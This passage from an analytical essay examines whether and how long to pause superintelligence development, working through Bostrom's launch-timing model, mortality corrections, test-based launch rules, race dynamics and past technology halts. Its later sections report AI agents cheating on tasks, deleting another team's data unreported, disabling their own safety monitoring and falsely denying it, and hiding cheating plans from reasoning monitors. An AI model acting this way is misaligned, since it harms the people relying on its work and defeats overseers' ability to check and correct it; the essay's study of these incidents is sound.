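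Whether a year of work can lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points depends partly on how large the risk is. Researchers would need to remove less than a twenty-fifth of a 20% risk, but more than a third of a 2% risk.

### Finding the best launch date

The break-even point shows whether a particular delay is worthwhile, but not which delay is best. Bostrom works this out with a model in which the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same percentage every year. If the launch happens after t years, a person alive today can expect to live this many more years:

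E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time the person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the average lifespan afterwards. As in his now-or-never test, the mortality hazard is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The rate of safety progress is r. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

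Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. Waiting a little longer lowers it further, at a rate of rp per year. People also get to live another stretch of ordinary life, which is worth m₁, since one year is 1/1,400 of the lifespan at stake. On the other side, some people die who would have survived the launch, at a rate of m₀(1 − p). The best moment to launch comes when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

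rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p), so p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The time it takes the risk to fall to that level is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch once it reaches 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%. A starting risk of 5% is already below that, so it is best to launch at once. A starting risk of 20% takes eight months to fall far enough, and one of 50% takes a little over nine years. The 19% threshold is the same whatever the starting risk.

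Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rule of almost the same form for maximising humanity's chance of survival. The rule uses the background risk of extinction instead of the much higher chance that an individual dies, so at the same rate of safety progress it permits a launch risk of only 0.9%.

The table gives the best waits in Bostrom's model for several rates of progress.

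| Yearly fall in risk | Best risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

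(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table above has 31, a mistake that a reader found by recalculating it.)

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and pointless if safety improves very slowly, unless the risk is extremely high. The longest waits are worthwhile when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

One reader objected that the launch would never come, because people alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average, so they would make the same calculation and wait again. But the launch risk will have fallen by then, so someone who calculates a best wait of nine years and repeats the calculation a year later will get eight.

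Waiting longer than the best time also loses surprisingly few expected years of life. The reader who found the misprint considered a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year. Launching after eight months gives people about 1,120 more years on average, while launching after 11 years gives about 1,008. The longer wait gives up a tenth of the expected years but cuts the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. Anyone who puts even modest weight on future generations might prefer it.

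### Too many deaths in the model

Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people about the right number of remaining years but is more than three times the world's actual rate of 0.76%. This matters a great deal for timing, because the choice to wait another year should depend on how many people would die in that year, and the model greatly overstates that number.

This explains why waiting looks much worse in the model than in the simple break-even calculation. At a launch risk of 19%, the model requires another year's wait to lower the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile, while the simple calculation requires only 0.75.

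Bostrom does not publish results for the lower death rate, but they can be calculated from his formula. With m₀ at 0.76% and the risk falling by 10% a year, the level of risk at which it is best to launch drops from 19% to 6%. A 5% risk still justifies an immediate launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, and if it starts at 50%, from nine years to about 20.

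These longer waits are upper estimates, because the formula uses the death rate at the time of launch, and that rate will rise as the people alive today grow older. If it had reached 1% by launch, the best wait starting from a 20% risk would be between eight and nine years, which is still more than ten times as long as the original answer.

The correction can also reverse a decision to launch immediately. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point. In Bostrom's version, this is too little to justify the deaths during that year. At the actual death rate, a reduction of about 0.3 points is enough to justify the wait.

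Under the same formula, the answer depends heavily on age. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for an 80-year-old with a 5% yearly chance of dying is when the risk reaches about 32%. For a 50-year-old with a yearly chance of 0.4%, the figure is 3%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, and so has no reason to hurry for now.

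### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The basic model counts every year of life equally. Bostrom then adds a discount rate, a better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing utility in years of life. The table shows the effect of adding each in turn, assuming throughout that the risk falls by 10% a year. The last row uses the basic model with only the death rate changed.

| Assumptions | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
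|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after the launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing utility | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Basic model with the actual death rate | None | 11 years | 20 years | 24 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because a launch puts the next few decades at risk in return for centuries that come later. If those centuries count for less, the gamble is less attractive. With a 3% discount rate, the best level of risk at which to launch is:

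p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r) = 15%

Discounting has a much larger effect when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. The model counts only people alive today, and with 2.5% of them dying each year, fewer than 2,000 would be left by then, so such a wait is hardly different from never launching.

A better life after the launch favors launching sooner, because each year of delay then postpones something good. But it can justify only so much risk. At a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, it is best to wait whenever the launch risk is above 34%, however wonderful life would become, because another year of safety work then raises people's chance of living to enjoy it.

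A better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If life after the launch is no better than before, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

Diminishing utility makes people less willing to risk the years they already expect for a chance of many more. This lengthens the best delay, partly reversing the reduction that came from assuming better lives. If the starting risk is 50%, it is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%, so even fairly cautious people in this version accept roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

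Using the actual, lower death rate makes less difference once the model includes discounting and better lives, because deaths are no longer the only major loss from waiting. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 11 if the initial risk is 50%, and from zero to a little over two years if the initial risk is 20%.

### A pause once AGI exists

In the model so far, superintelligence is ready to launch today and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then divides the time before full deployment into the period before AGI is available and a possible pause afterward. He expects safety research to progress fastest early in the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work, and to slow as they solve the easier problems.

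In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and a pause has four stages. The last column shows what happens to a launch risk that starts at 50%.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

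The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. If the risk starts at 1%, it is best not to pause.

Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the stages does, because in the model waiting is worthwhile only until safety progress slows. The lengths of the pauses therefore follow from the stages Bostrom chose. If the period of fast progress lasted three years instead of one, the best pause could easily be two years longer. The model supports pausing while safety research is unusually productive, but it is not evidence that this will last about a year. A different rate of safety progress could change every figure in the table.

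The best pause also depends on how many people die during it. Suppose medicine cut the death rate to 0.07% a year as soon as AGI became available, without a full launch. The best pause from a 50% risk would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate were 1.5% instead of 3%. The world's actual death rate lies between 0.07% and the 2.5% in Bostrom's main scenarios, so at a 3% discount rate the best pause would be between 1.3 and 6.3 years.

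If near-human AI instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the mortality hazard to 5%, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

Bostrom gives another example of how medicine could make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might postpone AGI for 50 years. Most people alive today could still expect to see it, and their risk of dying during the wait would be no greater than their risk of dying over less than ten years at current mortality rates.

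### Letting test results decide

Nobody will know the launch risk exactly, so Bostrom also models a developer who learns about it from tests. When AGI first becomes available, the developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the risk, and the developer runs a new test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth.

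The chance that the system fails a test equals its launch risk at that moment. A system with a 30% chance of killing everyone, for example, has a 30% chance of failing. After each result the developer updates the probability of each possible risk level using Bayes' rule:

New probability after a pass ∝ old probability × (1 − risk)

New probability after a failure ∝ old probability × risk

By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. The developer's estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. A single test is therefore informative, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

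If a developer can run tests, the best plan is a rule for when to launch rather than a fixed date. In the scenario where AGI is available now, following this rule means an average wait of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and nearly nine years if it was 99%. Without tests, the best wait is 3.9 years, whatever the true risk.

Testing does not always make the launch safer. In that scenario, it lengthens the average wait by about a year and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, where progress stays faster for longer, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The expected benefit of testing is never negative, because a developer can always ignore the results. But it is at most 3.6% in Bostrom's eight scenarios.

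He points out that the tests are infrequent and weak by design, so better ones could help more. But tests could also help less than the model suggests, because it assumes that dangerous systems fail in proportion to the danger, and a system that recognised a test and behaved well until its release would pass. Developers would also have to be willing to hold back a system that failed.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

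If safety work becomes much more productive once AGI exists, it may be worth reaching AGI sooner. Bostrom tests this by letting the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI and choose the length of the pause. This is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In one scenario, AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. If an immediate launch carries a 20% risk, the best plan would be to obtain AGI now, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching, which would reduce the risk to about 10%. Without the acceleration, the best launch would come nine years after that one, with a risk of about 8%. Accepting the two extra percentage points of risk seems worthwhile, because nine years of deaths at the actual rate are equivalent to about seven percentage points of extinction risk.

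The same plan is best in Bostrom's model when the risk starts at 50%, but it is much harder to defend in that case. Launching after 1.3 years carries a risk of about 26%, compared with 16% for a launch ten years later. The extra wait lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points, while ten years of deaths equal about 7.5 points, so on a simple count of lives the acceleration does more harm than good. It comes out best in Bostrom's model because the model combines a death rate that is too high with a discount rate and a better life after the launch.

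Getting to AGI quickly is therefore a good idea only if the first developer to reach it is able to stop, and either the risk is moderate or the later pause is unusually productive. Bostrom thinks the date of AGI may be hard to change much, and that slightly changing the length of the pause probably matters more than changing that date by the same amount.

Critics have paid more attention to the part of the slogan about speed than to the part about pausing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The researcher Jan Kulveit predicted in a comment that people would use the paper as vague support for acceleration, despite its statement that it does not back any particular policy. Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He also wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively,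 the interests of those alive today would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

Bostrom's model also leaves out any danger from the AGI itself while its developers hold it back. In reality someone could steal the system, or it could escape their control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a danger that continues during a pause and compares it with the protection that the extra research provides later. If the danger starts at w per month and research reduces it at a rate m, a pause of δ months adds:

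Added exposure = w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

If the danger starts at 0.2% a month and research reduces it by about 10% a month, a six-month pause adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would add 1.2 points and only make things worse.

The paper also describes an important drawback of pausing late. An early pause protects the steps that come soon after it, and developers who pause later take those steps without that protection. The benefit of waiting is that more advanced systems can make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from them may apply better to later systems.

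The benefit of the brief pause Bostrom has in mind could easily outweigh the risk of holding the system. In his scenario, the first 3.6 months cut a 20% launch risk by about six percentage points. At the rates in the example above, holding the system for that long would add about 0.6 percentage points of risk. The pause would stop being worthwhile only if holding the system were roughly ten times as dangerous, or if researchers learned far less during the pause than Bostrom expects.

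## How much safer would a delay make AI, and could it become permanent?

Every timing model depends on how fast the risk falls during a delay, which nobody has measured. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes 10% a year as an example. McAleese guesses one percentage point a year, and Bostrom tries figures from 1% to 90%. Anyone choosing among these figures has to rely on arguments about how technologies become safe and on the behaviour of today's AI models.

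### Three views of safety progress

Barnett thinks a delay would achieve very little. In his view, people made aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthetics safer by putting them into wide use, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in the next version. A halt would interrupt that process. He thinks language models are improving in the same way, since they have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety rules.

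Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before AGI, because researchers can study only its predecessors and do not know which algorithms it will use. He would save most of the delay until AGI is built and they can study it.

Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work.

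The table shows how long the launch risk would take to reach 1% if it fell by the same percentage every year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 years | 37 years |
| 25% | 10 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 80% | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |

The ten-year postponement in *AI 2040* would be long enough for a 20% risk if safety work removed about a quarter of the remaining risk each year. The second column is not an extreme case, since Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

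However, a delay can be worthwhile without making AI safe. A one-year delay must lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points to break even. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year before AGI, so an extra year would take one point off a 20% risk. But safety work after AGI would have removed some of that risk anyway. If a 1.3-year pause after AGI cuts the remaining risk by nearly half, as in another of his scenarios, the extra year lowers the final risk by only about half a point. With these figures, the extra year breaks even only if the risk starts at about 29% or more.

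Barnett's conclusion depends more on his low estimate of the risk than on his view of how technologies become safe. If the risk is 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove three quarters of it to offset the harm of the delay, which is implausible on any of the three views.

A halt can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than it lasts. Lifland's group estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay them by two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A three-day delay could cause at most about half a million deaths, which would be offset if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by 0.006 percentage points. By contrast, a rule that kept each new model out of AI research for its first 14 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

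### Learning from accidents

Anaesthesia fits Barnett's account well. Doctors made it much safer without ever ceasing to operate. In 2012 Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues reviewed studies from around the world and found that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone had fallen from 357 per million anaesthetics before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

The history of aircraft is more mixed. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months, killing 56 people. Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a Comet's body in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in 1958. The crashes exposed a fault the designers had missed, as Barnett would expect, but engineers needed a laboratory experiment to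 explain it and a four-year halt to fix it.

In both cases people survived to learn from the failures, but a failed launch of superintelligence might leave nobody to investigate. Barnett's argument can still work if dangerous faults show up first in weaker systems, where they do limited harm. It fails if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with behaving badly, because its record would look excellent until it became dangerous. Barnett replies that this kind of deception is only a logical possibility, with no evidence for it.

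Learning through use is also a better argument against banning AI products than against developing new ones more slowly. As one reader told Barnett, people adapt more easily when change is gradual. If companies released a new generation of models every year instead of every three months, users would have four times as long to find the faults in each.

### Do newer models behave better?

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the results of a test that gives AI agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file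 that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. So very capable models don't have to cheat often, and some developers have been much better than others at preventing it.

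The results compare models at a single time, so they do not show how fast models are improving. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that performs a million tasks cheats about 8,000 times. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without one, and the conclusion holds only for situations like those in the test.

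Measured rates of cheating also depend on how closely researchers look and what they tell the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and examined every attempt. When the models had no special instructions, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating, whereas an earlier government audit of a hacking benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of logs. Forbidding cheating and threatening automatic failure cut the rate of attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated successfully, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

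Some models are also dishonest about what they have done. Constantin (2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked (*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Stokel-Walker reports that agents took unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). So Barnett can no longer say that deception by AI is only a logical possibility. But these tests do not show that any model is hiding a long-term plan, since a model might deny cheating simply because its training rewarded answers that people liked.

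Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a sign that a model will behave worse when more is at stake. This view has some experimental support. In August, Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

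By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). OpenAI then described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

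The clustering in May and June might mean that newer models behave better, or that OpenAI has not yet found or published the later cases. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents performed. But the incidents show that such failures happen outside tests designed to provoke them, and developers can learn from these failures while the harm is still limited. Anaesthetists similarly began to collect reports in the 1970s of mistakes that had nearly harmed patients.

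An earlier experiment at OpenAI shows how apparent progress can be misleading. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues, describes training a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat before acting. When the researchers penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to leave the plan out but mostly went on cheating. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved far more than it had.

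This was one experiment, and it does not show that newer models hide their cheating in the same way. But hidden faults would weaken the safety tests in Bostrom's model. Suppose a system is equally likely to have an 80% or a 1% chance of killing everyone, and its chance of failing a safety test is the same as its chance of killing everyone. After it passes, the chance that it is the more dangerous kind falls from 50% to 17%. If training has hidden half of the faults that the test would have caught, the chance falls only to 38%, but a developer who did not know this would still estimate 17%.

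### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits, but he does not estimate how likely they are. For example, developers elsewhere might keep working, or a pause might exempt the armed forces, making AI development more secret and more focused on weapons.

A pause could also end with a dangerous jump in capability. If a government stopped companies from training larger models but let them buy chips and improve algorithms, they could train a much stronger model as soon as the pause ended. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If the supply of AI chips also doubled each year, a company could train a model after a two-year pause with the equivalent of 2² × 2³ = 32 times as much computing power as before. Without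 the pause, people would have had time to get used to several weaker models first.

Such a jump would not make powerful AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause, and a government could reduce the danger by lifting the limit in stages. It could also restrict chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the jump in the example would be eightfold rather than 32-fold. *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) argues that stopping AI is possible but that a halt needs to target chips.

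Algorithms are harder to control, because researchers can develop many ideas on modest computers and share them as text. If the computing power needed to train a model kept halving every eight months, one that now takes 10,000 chips would take only one chip after about nine years. Bostrom warns that a pause might last until people could build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, and by then no government could stop them. A ban on algorithm research would slow this progress, but enforcing it would require watching researchers closely. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

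Badly designed rules could delay cures and lead to deaths without making anyone safer. Suppose a law requires the same lengthy safety report for a medical tool as for the most powerful general model. Hospitals get the tool later, while the developer of the powerful model submits the report and continues as before. Safety researchers may also spend time on paperwork instead of working to reduce the risk.

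Bostrom also worries that a pause could come too early. If an early pause seemed pointless, people might be less willing to pause later, when pausing would help more. Even an unsuccessful call for a pause could discredit the people who made it if no disaster followed.

A partial test of this came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The leading companies carried on, and the catastrophe that many signatories feared has not happened. Yet support for slowing down has grown since. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not. The failed call for a pause therefore did not end support for slowing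 down, but an actual pause that did economic damage and achieved nothing could have a different effect.

### Could a temporary pause last forever?

The last danger Bostrom lists is that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to someone who means to go swimming but puts it off every time because the water is cold. Leaders could want superintelligence eventually but always prefer not to launch it today.

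Leaders could keep extending a ban even if none of them procrastinates. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each group would rather wait a few more decades, and by then a similar group will have replaced it. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single dominant power or an international body could keep delaying. He also expects a pause to be harder to end if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

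Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its safety benefit. The estimates here use Bostrom's lifespans (40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it) and the world's actual death rate. A one-year pause that cuts the launch risk from 20% to 10% is better than launching immediately only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If the same reduction takes ten years, the limit is about 5%. Both limits would be higher if ordinary medicine might eventually extend lives as well.

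wolajacy thinks a pause would probably be very hard to reverse. On this account, AI progress has two causes, the steady improvement of chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up. Only the improvement of chips would then push AI forward. The title of the essay calls the present the best chance to make the jump that humanity will ever have.

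AI went through such winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, when results disappointed funders. Funding returned both times. It might return faster after a pause, because investors would already know that the technology worked, and companies could keep earning money from existing models in the meantime.

Progress would also continue without a boom. If chips provide twice as much computing power per dollar every two years, a tenfold increase in computing power takes nearly seven years at constant spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year, which gives a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. The end of the boom could therefore make the progress that comes from more computing power four or five times slower.

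A collapse in investment would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump after the pause, because companies that can't raise money wouldn't stockpile chips. Critics of pausing can raise both worries, but it's unlikely that both would fully come true.

Grace answered the general worry that a delay could become permanent three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared. She writes that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who does not want help putting out the fire, in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks they trust the present generation too much and future generations too little, since future generations will be just as able to decide to restart.

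Her reply is persuasive about a permanent ban, but a long temporary one could also deprive people alive today of their chance at a much longer life. For most of them, a 60-year halt would be nearly as bad as a permanent one, even if their grandchildren then restarted AI and benefited from it.

### What happened to earlier halts?

Several governments and scientific communities have stopped work on a technology because they thought it was dangerous, with very different results.

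| What stopped | When it began | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined genes from different species | 1974 | About seven months | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California |
| US funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous | 2014 | About three years | The government adopted a new review process |
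| Civilian supersonic flight over land in the United States | 1973 | More than 50 years | President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban in 2025 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | After a 1987 referendum | Italy still has no working reactors | – |

During the two short halts, scientists and officials had the definite task of writing safety rules, and many researchers were eager to resume. The two long halts had no such task, and the technologies stayed unpopular because of noise or fear of accidents. These four examples suggest that an AI pause should have a clear condition for ending, but they are too few to show how likely a pause is to become permanent.

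Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. This interrupted sales but not the development of stronger models, so it is weak evidence of how a longer pause would end.

A pause can include a condition for ending it. In the one Irving defends, the company resumes training if its competitors do not pause too. He admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing. A government could similarly allow AGI once it met certain safety standards, though Bostrom thinks those standards would be hard to specify precisely enough.

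Nuclear power shows that a technology can stall for decades even when people still know how it works. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although no national law banned them. Companies had already canceled many orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Stricter rules after the accident raised costs further. When construction resumed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, few companies had recent experience building reactors. The two new reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

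Abandoning nuclear power also led to deaths. Germany shut reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed its last ones in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal and other fossil fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air.

However, France built most of its reactors while American orders were collapsing, and China is building many today. The precedent therefore shows that one country can give up a useful technology for a very long time, but not that the whole world would. AI may be easier to restart than nuclear power. Utilities that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, whereas there is no comparable substitute for a cure for ageing. Developers can also store a trained model and run it years later, while engineers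 who know how to build reactors retire and take their expertise with them.

Even so, Italy closed its last nuclear power reactors in 1990 and still had none 36 years later. An AI halt of that length would last for most of the 40 years the average person alive today has left.

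## Does slowing down hand the lead to less careful developers?

One company or one country can't halt AI for decades on its own, because others will carry on. If those others are less careful, stopping could make AI more dangerous, because the careful developer would give up its lead and a reckless one could reach superintelligence first. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It wanted developers to prepare a way to slow down or pause in case AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage, but it warned that a developer who slowed down alone could make everyone less safe.

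### When stopping raises the risk

Suppose a careful developer could launch superintelligence now with a 10% chance of killing everyone, or wait and lower the risk to 5%. A less careful rival would launch with a risk of 20%. If the careful developer waits, the rival finishes first with probability q. All these numbers are invented. The risk from waiting is:

Risk from waiting = q × 20% + (1 − q) × 5%

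This is lower than 10% only if q is below one third. In general, waiting reduces the risk if:

q < (careful risk now − careful risk later) / (rival's risk − careful risk later)

The limit changes a great deal with the other estimates.

| Careful launch now | Careful launch later | Rival's launch | Waiting is safer if the rival's chance of finishing first is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
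| 10% | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% | 47% |

People who oppose stopping usually think that rivals are close behind and much more dangerous, or that waiting would achieve little. Those who want to stop think extra time would help a lot, and that nobody knows how to launch superintelligence safely, so it matters less who goes first. They also hope a pause would persuade rivals to pause too, which would lower q.

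The formula includes only the risk of extinction, but many people also fear what an authoritarian government would do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. If a successful launch by the rival is worth only three quarters as much as one by the careful developer, the rival's launch loses 40% of the possible value on average (1 − 0.8 × 0.75). The limit on q then falls from one third to one seventh.

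The race argument also weakens the argument from delayed cures. A treatment for ageing would save as many lives if a rival invented it. If the rival is nine months behind, a pause by the leader can delay the treatment by at most nine months, however long the pause lasts. That delay would cause at most about 47 million deaths. A fall of 0.6 percentage points in the risk of extinction would offset them. So the more certain we are that someone else will soon build superintelligence, the fewer deaths one developer's pause can cause through delay. The case against such a pause must then depend on the rival being more dangerous.

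### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (*recursive self-improvement*). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

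He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

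Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. If projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party got ahead, he expects they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, which would lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety work.

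In November Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also defended his company's "Race to the Top", which means adopting good safety practices that attract talented recruits, so that competitors copy them. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

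Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei calls this delay very substantial, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Sam Altman replied to the September essay within hours, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, but he did not say how much OpenAI would slow down. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Grech also reports that President Trump rejected pacing, saying it would give China a competitive advantage, and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies later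 recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, however.

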